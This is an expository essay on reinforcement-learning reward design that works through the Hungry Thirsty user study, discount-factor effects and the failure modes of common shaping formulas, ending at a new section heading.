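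Examples also rarely explain the size of the bonus, although its ratio to the penalty for failure determines how much risk the agent should accept. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These returns rank the three outcomes correctly. But a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, even though the person in Knox's example does not prefer it.

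With these numbers, driving earns more on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash. To make a 10% risk unacceptable, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty above 90. Unity's GridWorld example gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a pit and nothing otherwise. If an agent can also avoid the pit by doing nothing, any attempt with a better than even chance of success earns more on average than staying still. This may be fine in a game, but a designer who copies the numbers for a delivery vehicle is accepting trips with an almost 50% chance of an accident.

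### Rewards between −1 and 1

Unity recommends keeping the total reward between two decisions within −1 to 1, because values outside this range can make training unstable. Large rewards can cause large adjustments to the agent's neural network. Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards combined with a high learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, make it harder to finish learning in a fixed time.

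A designer can always meet the rule safely by multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The guide doesn't mention that the number must be the same for every reward. Shrinking only the rewards that are too large changes the ratios between rewards. In Knox's example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination, and clipping turns these into −1 and +1. This raises the collision risk below which a trip is worth making from about one in a million to one half.

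The rule varies as people repeat it. In the main text of Unity's guide, the limit applies to the sum of rewards between decisions, but in the summary it applies to "any given reward". Five rewards of 1 between two decisions would meet the summary's limit but total five times the main text's limit. In *Need some suggestions*, a thread on Unity's forum, a respondent repeats the stricter version and calculates that a designer who adds five rewards per decision should keep each between -0.2 and 0.2. In *Maximum recommended reward*, a thread on the forum for Ray, a software framework with its own reinforcement learning library, a respondent considers a range from 0 to 100 acceptable if the reward rises smoothly over a good episode.

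This disagreement matters less than it may seem, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the objective unchanged. Unity's advice to favour positive rewards can do more damage. Its guides say that positive rewards are often more helpful than negative ones for shaping behaviour, and that excessive negative rewards may stop an agent from learning anything useful. But replacing a penalty for each bad step with a bonus for each good one shifts the rewards instead of rescaling them. In Unity's 3DBall example, the agent receives +0.1 for every step on which it keeps a ball balanced, which suits a task where it should balance the ball for as long as possible. In a task that should end soon, a bonus for every step rewards the agent for delaying the finish.

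### A discount factor of 0.99

Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and a lower discount factor can make learning more stable. In deep reinforcement learning, Knox has usually seen factors of 0.99 or lower. How much a given factor discounts rewards over a period of time depends on the length of a time step, which is easy to overlook when copying the number.

The weight of a reward n steps away is γⁿ, so it falls to 10% when

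n = ln 0.1 / ln γ

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward falls to 10% of its value after about 229 steps. Knox converts this into seconds for driving, where a step often lasts a tenth of a second, and gets 22.9 seconds. The reward falls to 1% after 45.8 seconds, so events a minute away have hardly any effect. With γ = 0.9 it falls to 10% after 2.2 seconds, and with γ = 0.999 after almost four minutes. For a robot controller that runs a hundred times a second and uses 0.99, the same drop takes 2.3 seconds.

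Changing the discount factor γ can also change which behaviour is best. In one of Knox's examples, the agent can repeat either of two loops, each two steps long. The first loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The first is better if γ is below 0.5, because 1 is then more than 2γ, and the second is better if γ is above 0.5. Sutton and Barto set the same problem as an exercise.

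Knox therefore distinguishes the task's discount factor, which defines the return the designer cares about, from the algorithm's discount factor, which can make learning more stable but somewhat changes the objective being pursued. Booth and colleagues note that the discount factor is formally part of the task, although people typically choose it to suit the algorithm. A designer who has only seen γ used for both may accidentally change the task while trying to fix the training.

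Booth and colleagues tested how the discount factor affects which rewards work well. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. They compared 5,196 reward functions, each made of four numbers, and trained agents by *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. Some rewards that did well with one factor did badly with another. Across their experiments, which also varied the learning rate and the algorithm, the rankings of the rewards under different settings had little or no correlation.

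These scores add up performance over all of training, so a reward can rank low because the agent learned slowly from it, even if it sets the right objective. The result also comes from only one small task. Still, it is a good reason not to consider a reward tested just because it worked with a discount factor of 0.99, and to be careful about copying a reward without its original settings.

Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends. The algorithm may still need to discount, and its agent may then pursue something slightly different from the defined task. The designer can detect this by scoring the agent on its undiscounted return.

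### Courses that teach the pitfalls

Some courses and textbooks cover bad rewards. *Reward Design*, part of an open online course, teaches that the algorithm receives only a number, not the intention behind it, and that a stronger optimiser can magnify the difference between the two faster. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a short chapter in a book on deep reinforcement learning, covers the scale and frequency of rewards and how an agent may exploit them. Hahsler expects students to recognise when an agent has found a shortcut or when an added reward has replaced the true objective.

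Even careful material can give students a false sense of safety. In his slides, Hahsler explains potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in how promising a state is, and notes that it leaves the best policy unchanged. He then describes milestone rewards, such as a one-time bonus for picking up a key, as a simplified version of it, though he warns that they can mislead the agent. Potential-based shaping protects the best policy by offsetting a bonus with later deductions. If the agent keeps the bonus without those deductions, a detour to fetch a key it doesn't need may become worthwhile.

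Textbooks and courses also warn about faulty rewards more often than they explain how to find the fault. Unity offers a simple check before training, in which the designer controls the agent by hand and watches how it accumulates reward. This could expose the faulty reward in the falling robot example, but only if the designer thinks to drive the robot off the platform. In Knox's more systematic method, the designer describes two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, calculates the return of each, and checks that the better outcome has the higher return. Comparing outcomes that involve chance, as in his driving example, also tests whether the reward encourages the right amount of risk.

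He also advises writing the true reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function, so that the designer can plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true one falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping. He suggests constructing a reward by starting with the few measurable outcomes that separate success from failure, combining them in a weighted sum, and adjusting the weights until the resulting ranking matches the designer's own. He begins his slides with "There are no best practices!" and presents this advice as a sketch.

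Both lectures seem to come late in their courses. Knox gave his in the thirteenth week, and Hahsler's follows a section in the last chapter of Sutton and Barto's book. By that point students have probably spent most of the term training agents on rewards someone else wrote, with little occasion to ask why each step gives a reward of -1 or reaching the goal gives +1.

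## What trained practitioners did when asked to write a reward

Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, using the same food-and-water gridworld in which they had compared discount factors. Thirty participants from four US research universities had an hour each to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and they talked through their decisions as they worked. More than half submitted a reward that set the wrong objective when the food and water were far apart.

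To qualify, participants had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in other research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, five were research master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

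As before, the true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each later step. The best policy is therefore to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

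Walls block some direct routes. On a grid four cells wide, the food and water are between 3 and 9 steps apart, depending on which corners they occupy. The first 12 participants had a grid six cells wide, with distances of 5 to 16 steps. Booth and colleagues switched to the smaller grid after watching those participants struggle.

The reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, which Booth and colleagues write in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The true objective corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 for every step without hunger. Participants had to train at least three agents before submitting their best configuration. During training they could see side-by-side graphs of the steps without hunger and the return from their own reward, so they had the information to notice when the two diverged.

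### How many rewards encoded the task

A poor result after training can come from a bad reward or from an algorithm that learned badly. To separate the two, Booth and colleagues used *value iteration*, which calculates a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the task. For a given placement of food and water, they calculated one policy from [0, 0, 1, 1] and another from the participant's reward and discount factor, and ran both for 100 episodes. If the two policies had the same total number of steps without hunger, the reward was valid for that placement. A reward that was valid for all 12 placements encoded the task.

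| Valid rewards | Six-cell grid | Four-cell grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water in adjacent corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Food and water in opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The other 16 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed at least in the hardest placements. At least 11 people therefore had a reward that worked when the food was near the water and failed when it was far away.

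Participants could easily have missed this in their own tests. Each new agent got a random placement, and opposite corners, the hard case, came up one time in three. A participant who trained only the required three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing it.

With only thirty participants, these results also allow only a rough estimate of how often two participants' rewards fail together. If 17% of rewards fail in every adjacent placement and 53% in every opposite one, Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that the rewards of two randomly chosen participants both fail in 11.3% of placements, compared with 8.3% if failures were independent. This excess over chance is much smaller than the tenfold one in Knight and Leveson's experiment, partly because failures this common often coincide by chance.

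### Participant P25's reward

One participant, P25, reasoned aloud that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst seemed better than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore assigned the maximum of 1.0 to neither, 0.3 to hunger alone, −0.35 to thirst alone, and −1.0 to both. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

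Assume that an agent that drinks on every step never becomes thirsty. It is then always hungry but not thirsty, and receives a reward of 0.3 per step. It could instead make a round trip to the food, where it would eat for ten steps on average and become thirsty on the last of them. The table shows the undiscounted rewards for a trip on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Reward per step | Food 9 steps away | Food 3 steps away |
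|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Eat for nine steps, neither hungry nor thirsty | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat once more as thirst sets in | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | −9.0 | −3.0 |
| Drink | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Return from the trip | | 2.65 in 29 steps | 6.85 in 17 steps |
| Return from drinking for as many steps | 0.3 | 8.7 | 5.1 |

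With the food 9 steps away, the walk back cancels all the reward the agent gained from eating at 1.0 per step. Most trips go worse, because the chance of covering 9 steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and an agent that gets thirsty on the way has to turn back without eating. Including these failed trips, the policy that Booth and colleagues wanted earns about −0.08 per step, or roughly −17 over 200 steps, compared with 60 for drinking.

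With the food 3 steps away, the agent arrives in time on 73% of trips, and the average rises to about 0.32 per step. This is almost the same as the 0.30 for drinking, so small details of the simulation could determine which policy is best.

P25's mistake was to choose the sizes of the numbers without working out what they would add up to over an episode. The reward [−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0] ranks the four states in the same order as P25's, but it makes trips to the food worthwhile at both distances, because waiting at the water now loses 0.5 per step. At 9 steps the trips still lose about 0.39 per step, but waiting loses more.

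The same calculation explains how a reward can be valid in one placement and invalid in another. Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], under which drinking earns 0.5 per step. Round trips earn more than that if the food is 3 steps away (about 0.62 per step) and less if it is 9 steps away (about 0.39). This matches Booth and colleagues' finding that the reward was valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones.

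### Ranking states by how good they are

Most participants approached the task as P25 did. Booth and colleagues labelled every statement in the transcripts and grouped the 990 labels into themes, a method known as *thematic analysis*. They found that 83% of participants ranked how good it was to be in each state and turned that ranking into numbers. (The 83% whose rewards were valid in adjacent corners is a separate count that happens to give the same percentage.)

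Someone who assigns rewards this way grades each moment on its own. A learning algorithm adds the grades up, so a mediocre state the agent can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent state it can reach only occasionally. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards.

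Their conclusion rests on reading the transcripts, and the percentages allow for exceptions. If 25 people ranked states and 14 submitted rewards that were valid even for opposite corners, at least nine did both. Knowing that rewards accumulate did not guarantee a good reward function. P23 remarked that the agent would collect positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food, and that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes this worse. Yet the reward Booth and colleagues report for P23 gives 0.5 for being hungry at the water.

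The habit would be hard to notice in a real project, because two designers who rank states in the same order can choose quite different numbers, even though the agents trained on their rewards could both end up waiting at the water.

### Shaping without need

Any of the available algorithms could learn the task from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of the participants shaped their reward. For example, they rewarded the agent for not being thirsty or penalised it for being hungry. Following the textbook advice to reward what the agent should achieve would have led them to the unshaped reward.

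Participants had one reason to shape the reward. Booth and colleagues awarded the bonus for *cumulative* performance, the number of steps without hunger over all of training, and shaping lets many algorithms learn this task faster. But shaping did not always help. In a separate comparison on the six-cell grid, Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards that participants had tried at some point and that were valid in the easy placements. The plain reward did best for two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C.

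### Trial and error, and what people had heard

All but two participants tried more than one reward, and on average each tried about four. About half of them named a specific fault before making a change. P5, for instance, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply while the agent walked back to the water. Others guessed, such as P28, who ranked the states, set three of the reward values to match the ranking and gave the fourth "some arbitrary small value".

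Booth and colleagues sorted the ways people worked into six strategies: folklore, intuition, trial and error, hypotheses, random choice and reasoning. People often switched between them. They illustrate folklore with P25's remark, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". P27 instead reasoned about the same setting, arguing that the scaling factor should be large because the agent might rarely find food. Folklore is the strategy most likely to carry an error from one designer to another, since people who repeat a rule without its reason cannot tell where it stops applying. Booth and colleagues do not report how many people relied on folklore, so its share of the errors is unknown.

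A separate survey by Booth and colleagues gives more direct evidence of shared inputs. Its 24 respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two large companies or at two universities, and all had designed a reward within the past year. When asked how they wrote the first version of their latest reward, 15 said they had used someone else's, for example from a publication or a shared implementation. Respondents could choose several answers, and intuition was equally common. Only ten had specified a performance objective for the task.

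Twenty-two of the 24 (92%) had then refined the reward by trial and error, also the usual method in driving research. Most judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Only two scored example trajectories, a method close to the check that Knox teaches. Seven respondents had seen an agent use a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

Language models now carry out some of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the reward after seeing the results. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Of 30 design choices for such methods, many from earlier work, only four clearly helped. The paper cites the difficulties of Booth and colleagues' participants as a reason to doubt that human intuitions about revising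 rewards lead to good automated methods.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the algorithm used in the trials. To check for this *overfitting*, Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. A participant had overfitted if any of their earlier rewards clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of these algorithms. The comparison made sense only for the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid in the easy placements. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

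In the most striking example, P20 tried a reward with which a DDQN agent avoided hunger for 138,092 steps over 5,000 training episodes, or about 28 steps per episode. P20 submitted a different reward, with which an agent trained with the same algorithm avoided hunger for only 1,031 steps, or about one step every five episodes.

This definition of overfitting is broad, however. A difference of 20,000 steps was enough, which is four steps per 200-step episode. Most participants also had several earlier rewards and three algorithms, which gave them many chances to cross this threshold, sometimes by luck. Overfitting is therefore common under this definition, at 68%, but the typical loss may be far smaller than P20's.

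Overfitting is also a different problem from setting the wrong objective. P20's first and final rewards may specify the same behaviour, but an algorithm can learn it from one and fail with the other. Overfitting could still become a common cause if many teams tune their rewards with the same library's default algorithm, because all their rewards might stop working when someone changes the default.

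### Newer studies with practitioners

Two later studies extend these results. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. The rewards came from those Booth and colleagues had collected, some of them rescaled or shifted. Participants also saw 12 example trajectories, which the researchers had ranked by the true objective.

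Without further help, participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. The researchers had picked many of the pairs because they were difficult, including some with rewards that ranked states by their immediate value, so 65% probably understates how well people would do with ordinary pairs.

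The researchers then added a score for how well each reward's ranking of the trajectories matched the given ranking. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In Knox's driving example, a reward that ranks a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked gets one of six pairs wrong, so its score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with this score, and 95% when they also had a chart. They could in principle have worked out the same information from the trajectories, but one wrote that doing so on paper would have been very hard and slow.

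*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. All of them could see the return of each example landing under their current weights, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on these six practitioners' rewards touched down on the target in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five.

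With groups this small, one person can change the result. The standard error in the group without the score was also 0.20, as it would be if one of the five rewards had always worked and the other four never had. Still, both studies, like Booth and colleagues' experiment, suggest that trained people often misjudge a reward when they look at its numbers and do better when something makes them compare whole trajectories. Neither study records whether the participants who failed made the same mistake.

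### Whether teaching is the cause

None of these experiments included untrained people, so we can't tell whether training made the habit of ranking states more common, made it less common or had no effect. The participants' training also varied, since some could have qualified through research without taking a course.

Booth and colleagues cite evidence that people have this habit even without training. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied people who teach an agent by watching it and giving it reward as it acts, which requires no programming. These trainers tended to give more positive reward than negative. An agent that looks far ahead can then collect more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. It is the same fault as in Knox's gridworld, where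 an agent that gets +1 for each move towards the goal can step back and forth forever.

An agent that considers only the immediate reward avoids the problem, because it treats each reward as a judgment of what it has just done. Earlier researchers had all moved toward this approach without remarking on the pattern. They rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 for rewards written in advance, but for live human feedback they had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and in one case 0. One system used a factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away still counted for only 13% of its value.

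Live feedback differs from a written formula because a trainer can react when the agent starts going in circles, but in both settings people use reward to judge how the agent is doing at that moment. If this habit comes from ordinary intuition, then courses do not cause the error but fail to correct a mistake that students bring with them. The finding that 97% shaped their rewards fits this explanation, because the standard textbook's advice apparently did not override what felt natural. It also fits the explanation that practical courses teach people to prefer frequent rewards.

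The design of the experiment may also have encouraged the habit. Booth and colleagues asked for one number for each of four states, which makes it natural to grade the states individually. People asked to assign values to whole episodes might have thought more about totals. Hungry Thirsty also has no goal that ends the episode, so waiting in a tolerable state is unusually attractive. In a task with a clear finish, the same habit could produce other bugs or none.

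An experiment could test whether the error comes from intuition or teaching by giving several tasks to people with no training, people who had taken an ordinary course, and people who had practised calculating returns by hand. If the first two groups ranked states equally often and the third did so less, better teaching would reduce the error even though teaching had not caused it. Until then, intuition remains at least as likely a source as any textbook. It would also be harder to avoid, because hiring a second designer who had studied at a different university or from a different book would not remove it.

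## Common reward-shaping formulas and the errors they carry

Participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment had to choose their own reward values, but a designer with a more familiar task can start from a standard formula. Four formulas recur in the textbooks, toolkits and prompts described so far. Each works only under a certain condition and otherwise favours the wrong behaviour.

| Formula | Purpose | Behaviour it can wrongly favour | When it is safe |
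|---|---|---|---|
| Progress: +c for each move towards the goal | Frequent feedback on the way to a distant goal | Going in circles | A retreat costs as much as the approach earned |
| Step penalty: −c on every step | Finishing quickly | Failing early to end the episode | Success is the only ending, or failing early saves too little to be worthwhile |
| Survival bonus: +b on every step | Not falling over | Standing still, never finishing | Staying alive is the true objective |
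| Weighted sum: w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … | Combining several aims | Sacrificing one aim for another | The designer would accept every exchange the weights allow |

### Reward for progress

If d(s) is the distance from state s to the goal, the simplest progress reward gives a constant c when a move reduces d and 0 otherwise. An agent that would rarely reach the goal by chance then gets feedback on nearly every step. Knox and colleagues found that such rewards are common in driving research.

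*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure. The task was to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and no penalty when it rode further away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it was rewarded for the half of each circle that approached the goal and not penalised for the other half.

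Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote this passage and simplify the problem to a corridor of four cells with a goal at the end. Each move between cells gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move right between cells, so a move right now gives 2 and a move left still gives −1. A step right followed by a step left therefore gives 1. Without discounting, no reward at the goal is large enough to stop the agent from repeating this loop, because it can always go around once more before collecting the 100.

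Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, an agent in the second cell gets a return of about 102 by going straight to the goal and about 51 by stepping back and forth forever. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 104 and 501. A designer who tested the bonus at 0.99 would see the agent reach the goal and conclude that the formula works. If a colleague then copied the formula for a robot with short time steps and chose 0.999 for that reason, the agent would step back and forth forever instead of going to the goal.

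Subtracting 3 for each move to the left fixes the error. A round trip then earns a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the shaping rewards. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the general rule that, in tasks without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around every closed loop.

### Penalty per step

A step penalty gives −c on every step, usually with a reward G for success and sometimes a further loss L for failure. Suppose c = 1, G = 10 and L = 5, the goal is 20 steps away, and the agent can fail by falling off a ledge next to the start. Reaching the goal yields −20 + 10 = −10. Falling on the first step yields −1 − 5 = −6, so the best policy is to fall at once.

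If success takes n steps and failure takes m, success has the higher return only when G − cn > −L − cm, or:

c(n − m) < G + L

The left side is the total penalty the agent avoids by failing early, and the right side is the reward for success minus the reward for failure. In the example, the left side is 19 and the right side is 15, so the agent earns more by failing early. The same three numbers work for any goal fewer than 16 steps away, so a designer who tests them in a small room won't see the problem.

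*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of reward design, gives a similar formula as an example for grid navigation. The agent receives +10 if the next state is the goal and −1 otherwise. This reward is sound if the episode ends only at the goal. But if someone adds a pit beside the start, the formula treats it as another non-goal state, so falling in yields −1 and ends the episode. Reaching a goal n moves away yields 10 − (n − 1), which is less than −1 whenever the goal is more than 12 moves away, so the agent then does better by falling into the pit.

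An agent can also learn to fail even when the inequality holds. With the goal 10 steps away, the direct route yields 0 and falling yields −6. But an untrained agent that wanders for 100 steps before reaching the goal gets −90, so it may settle on falling before it finds the direct route, as in Unity's example. Here the reward ranks the policies correctly and the fault lies in the learning, but to someone watching the agent, this failure looks identical to one caused by the reward.

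### Bonus for staying alive

Designers of walking robots and balancing tasks often give the agent a bonus b for every step on which it has not failed. This rewards the agent for staying upright, even before it has learned anything else.

Changing the −1 in the ledge example to +1 creates the opposite error. Falling at once now yields 1 − 5 = −4, and reaching the goal in 20 steps yields 20 + 10 = 30. But if an episode can last 200 steps, standing still yields 200. The agent no longer jumps off the ledge, but it now has a strong reason to avoid the goal. To change that, the reward at the goal would have to exceed 180, the total bonus the agent gives up by finishing.

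With discounting and no limit on episode length, the condition is G > bγ / (1 − γ), where G is the goal reward and b is the bonus. For a bonus of 1, the goal reward must be more than 99 when γ is 0.99 and more than 999 when γ is 0.999. Goal rewards of 10 and 100 are both too small at the higher discount factor, even though they are many times the bonus.

Standing still can also be the best policy in a task with no goal. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for staying upright and another 0.5 for walking forward, and walking has a probability p of causing a fall on each step, which ends the episode. Walking has a return of 1.5 / (1 − γ(1 − p)) and standing has a return of 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, walking is better only if p is below about 0.005, or one fall in 200 steps. A robot that has just started to learn falls far more often than that, so it may well settle on standing before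 it walks reliably enough for walking to have the higher return.

### How endings bias imitation learning

The step penalty and the survival bonus go wrong for the same reason. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so the learning algorithm in effect values everything afterwards at 0. An agent that expects negative rewards can therefore improve its return by ending the episode, and one that expects positive rewards can do so by continuing. A designer may overlook this 0 because it comes with the definition of an episode.

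The same bias appears even when nobody has written a step penalty or a survival bonus. In *adversarial imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, while a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and the designer turns D into a reward. Two common choices are −log(1 − D) and log D. Both rise as the agent's actions become more like the expert's, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

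Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that a reward that is always positive acts as a survival bonus, and one that is always negative acts as a step penalty. They illustrate the survival bonus with two cells and a goal. The expert goes from cell 1 to cell 2 to the goal, while a rival policy steps back to cell 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives the step back a reward near 0, since the expert never took it. The rival therefore collects the reward for the first move twice, though it gets the reward for the final move two steps later than the expert does.

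With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a higher return than the loop only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final one. With the discriminator's outputs, the ratio is about 63%, so the loop has the higher return. At that ratio, γ would have to be below about 0.73 for the expert's route to have the higher return.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) reaches a similar result with an idealised discriminator that gives R for each action matching the expert's and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can either finish and collect R or alternate wrong and right actions forever, which yields γR + γ³R + … = γR / (1 − γ²). Alternating yields at least as much as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which is true for γ above about 0.618 and so for almost every discount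 factor in use.

A bias of this kind can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that the agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward for everything it did. On the one-legged Hopper, where episodes end when the robot falls, this agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It outperformed *behavioural cloning*, which trains an agent directly on the expert's actions. Jena and colleagues found that in simple gridworlds where episodes end only at the goal, a constant negative reward was enough to teach the agent to get there.

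The positive and negative rewards each fail when the conditions for ending an episode change. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a robot arm 600 human demonstrations of tasks it should finish quickly, and with the positive reward it failed completely. Jena and colleagues tested the negative reward in gridworlds where the agent can also end the episode by opening the wrong door or touching lava, and the agent learned inferior policies.

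Kostrikov and colleagues' fix is to have the discriminator also score what follows the end of an episode, so that the agent receives a learned reward there instead of an automatic 0. Jena and colleagues object that this treats all endings alike, so a wrong door can look as good as the right one. They prefer log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and prove that with an idealised discriminator, neither looping nor quitting early beats the expert's route. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already noticed that early in training, a real discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so this formula gives mostly negative rewards and the agent learns to end the episode. The proof does not cover this stage, and Jena and colleagues' experiments covered five small gridworlds with three random seeds, so the formula's advantage may not extend to tasks like walking.

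### Weighted sums

Most reward functions are weighted sums of several terms, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024). A self-driving car should reach its destination, obey traffic laws and avoid obstacles, but the learning algorithm needs a single number. The sums can become long. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur recalls a reward function at the games company Ubisoft that took almost 400 lines of code.

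The weights determine how much of one aim the robot will give up for another. Suppose a delivery robot loses 0.1 for every second it takes and 2 for every piece of furniture it hits. One collision then counts the same as 20 seconds of delay. If a shortcut saves 30 seconds and involves one collision, the robot gains 3 and loses 2, so it takes the shortcut. The designer may never have meant to let the robot trade collisions for time. Roy notes that some aims are not supposed to be traded for others, since a robot has to preserve its surroundings and also reach its target. In such cases, setting a limit on collisions and rewarding only the remaining aims expresses the objective more directly.

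A weighted sum cannot express some preferences, whatever the weights. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, either the first or the second policy gets a weighted score of at least 5, while the third always gets 4. A designer who prefers the third policy therefore cannot make it score highest by adjusting the weights.

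A weighted sum can also contain the other three formulas, and the errors they cause then depend on the total. If a walking robot gets a survival bonus of 1 per step and an energy penalty that averages 0.3, it nets 0.7 per step and still gains by staying upright. If someone later adds a joint-strain penalty that averages 0.9, the total becomes −0.2 per step, and the robot gets more total reward by falling early. Neither penalty is wrong by itself, so a reviewer who checked only the new line could approve it.

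Multiplying terms avoids some of these trade-offs but introduces another fault. In *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, the reward is forward speed multiplied by how well a small wheeled robot points in the commanded direction. The robots trained faster than before, but they drove in reverse when the command pointed behind them, because both factors were then negative and their product was positive. The tutorial notes that this may be acceptable for these robots, though it would hardly be acceptable for a vehicle that can only see forwards.

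### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe in any environment, and traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards of other kinds. Their method gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

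Over an episode, nearly all of these extra rewards cancel. For three moves, the discounted sum is:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N moves. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

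The optimal *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Klassen's slides show that potential-based shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. According to Roy, later researchers proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to initializing the learner's Q-values to the potential. It therefore has the same effect as following Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value estimates.

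Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, some of which would be unsafe in other tasks. A formula that is harmless in the task it was written for can therefore cause harm when reused in another.

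### Where the guarantee stops

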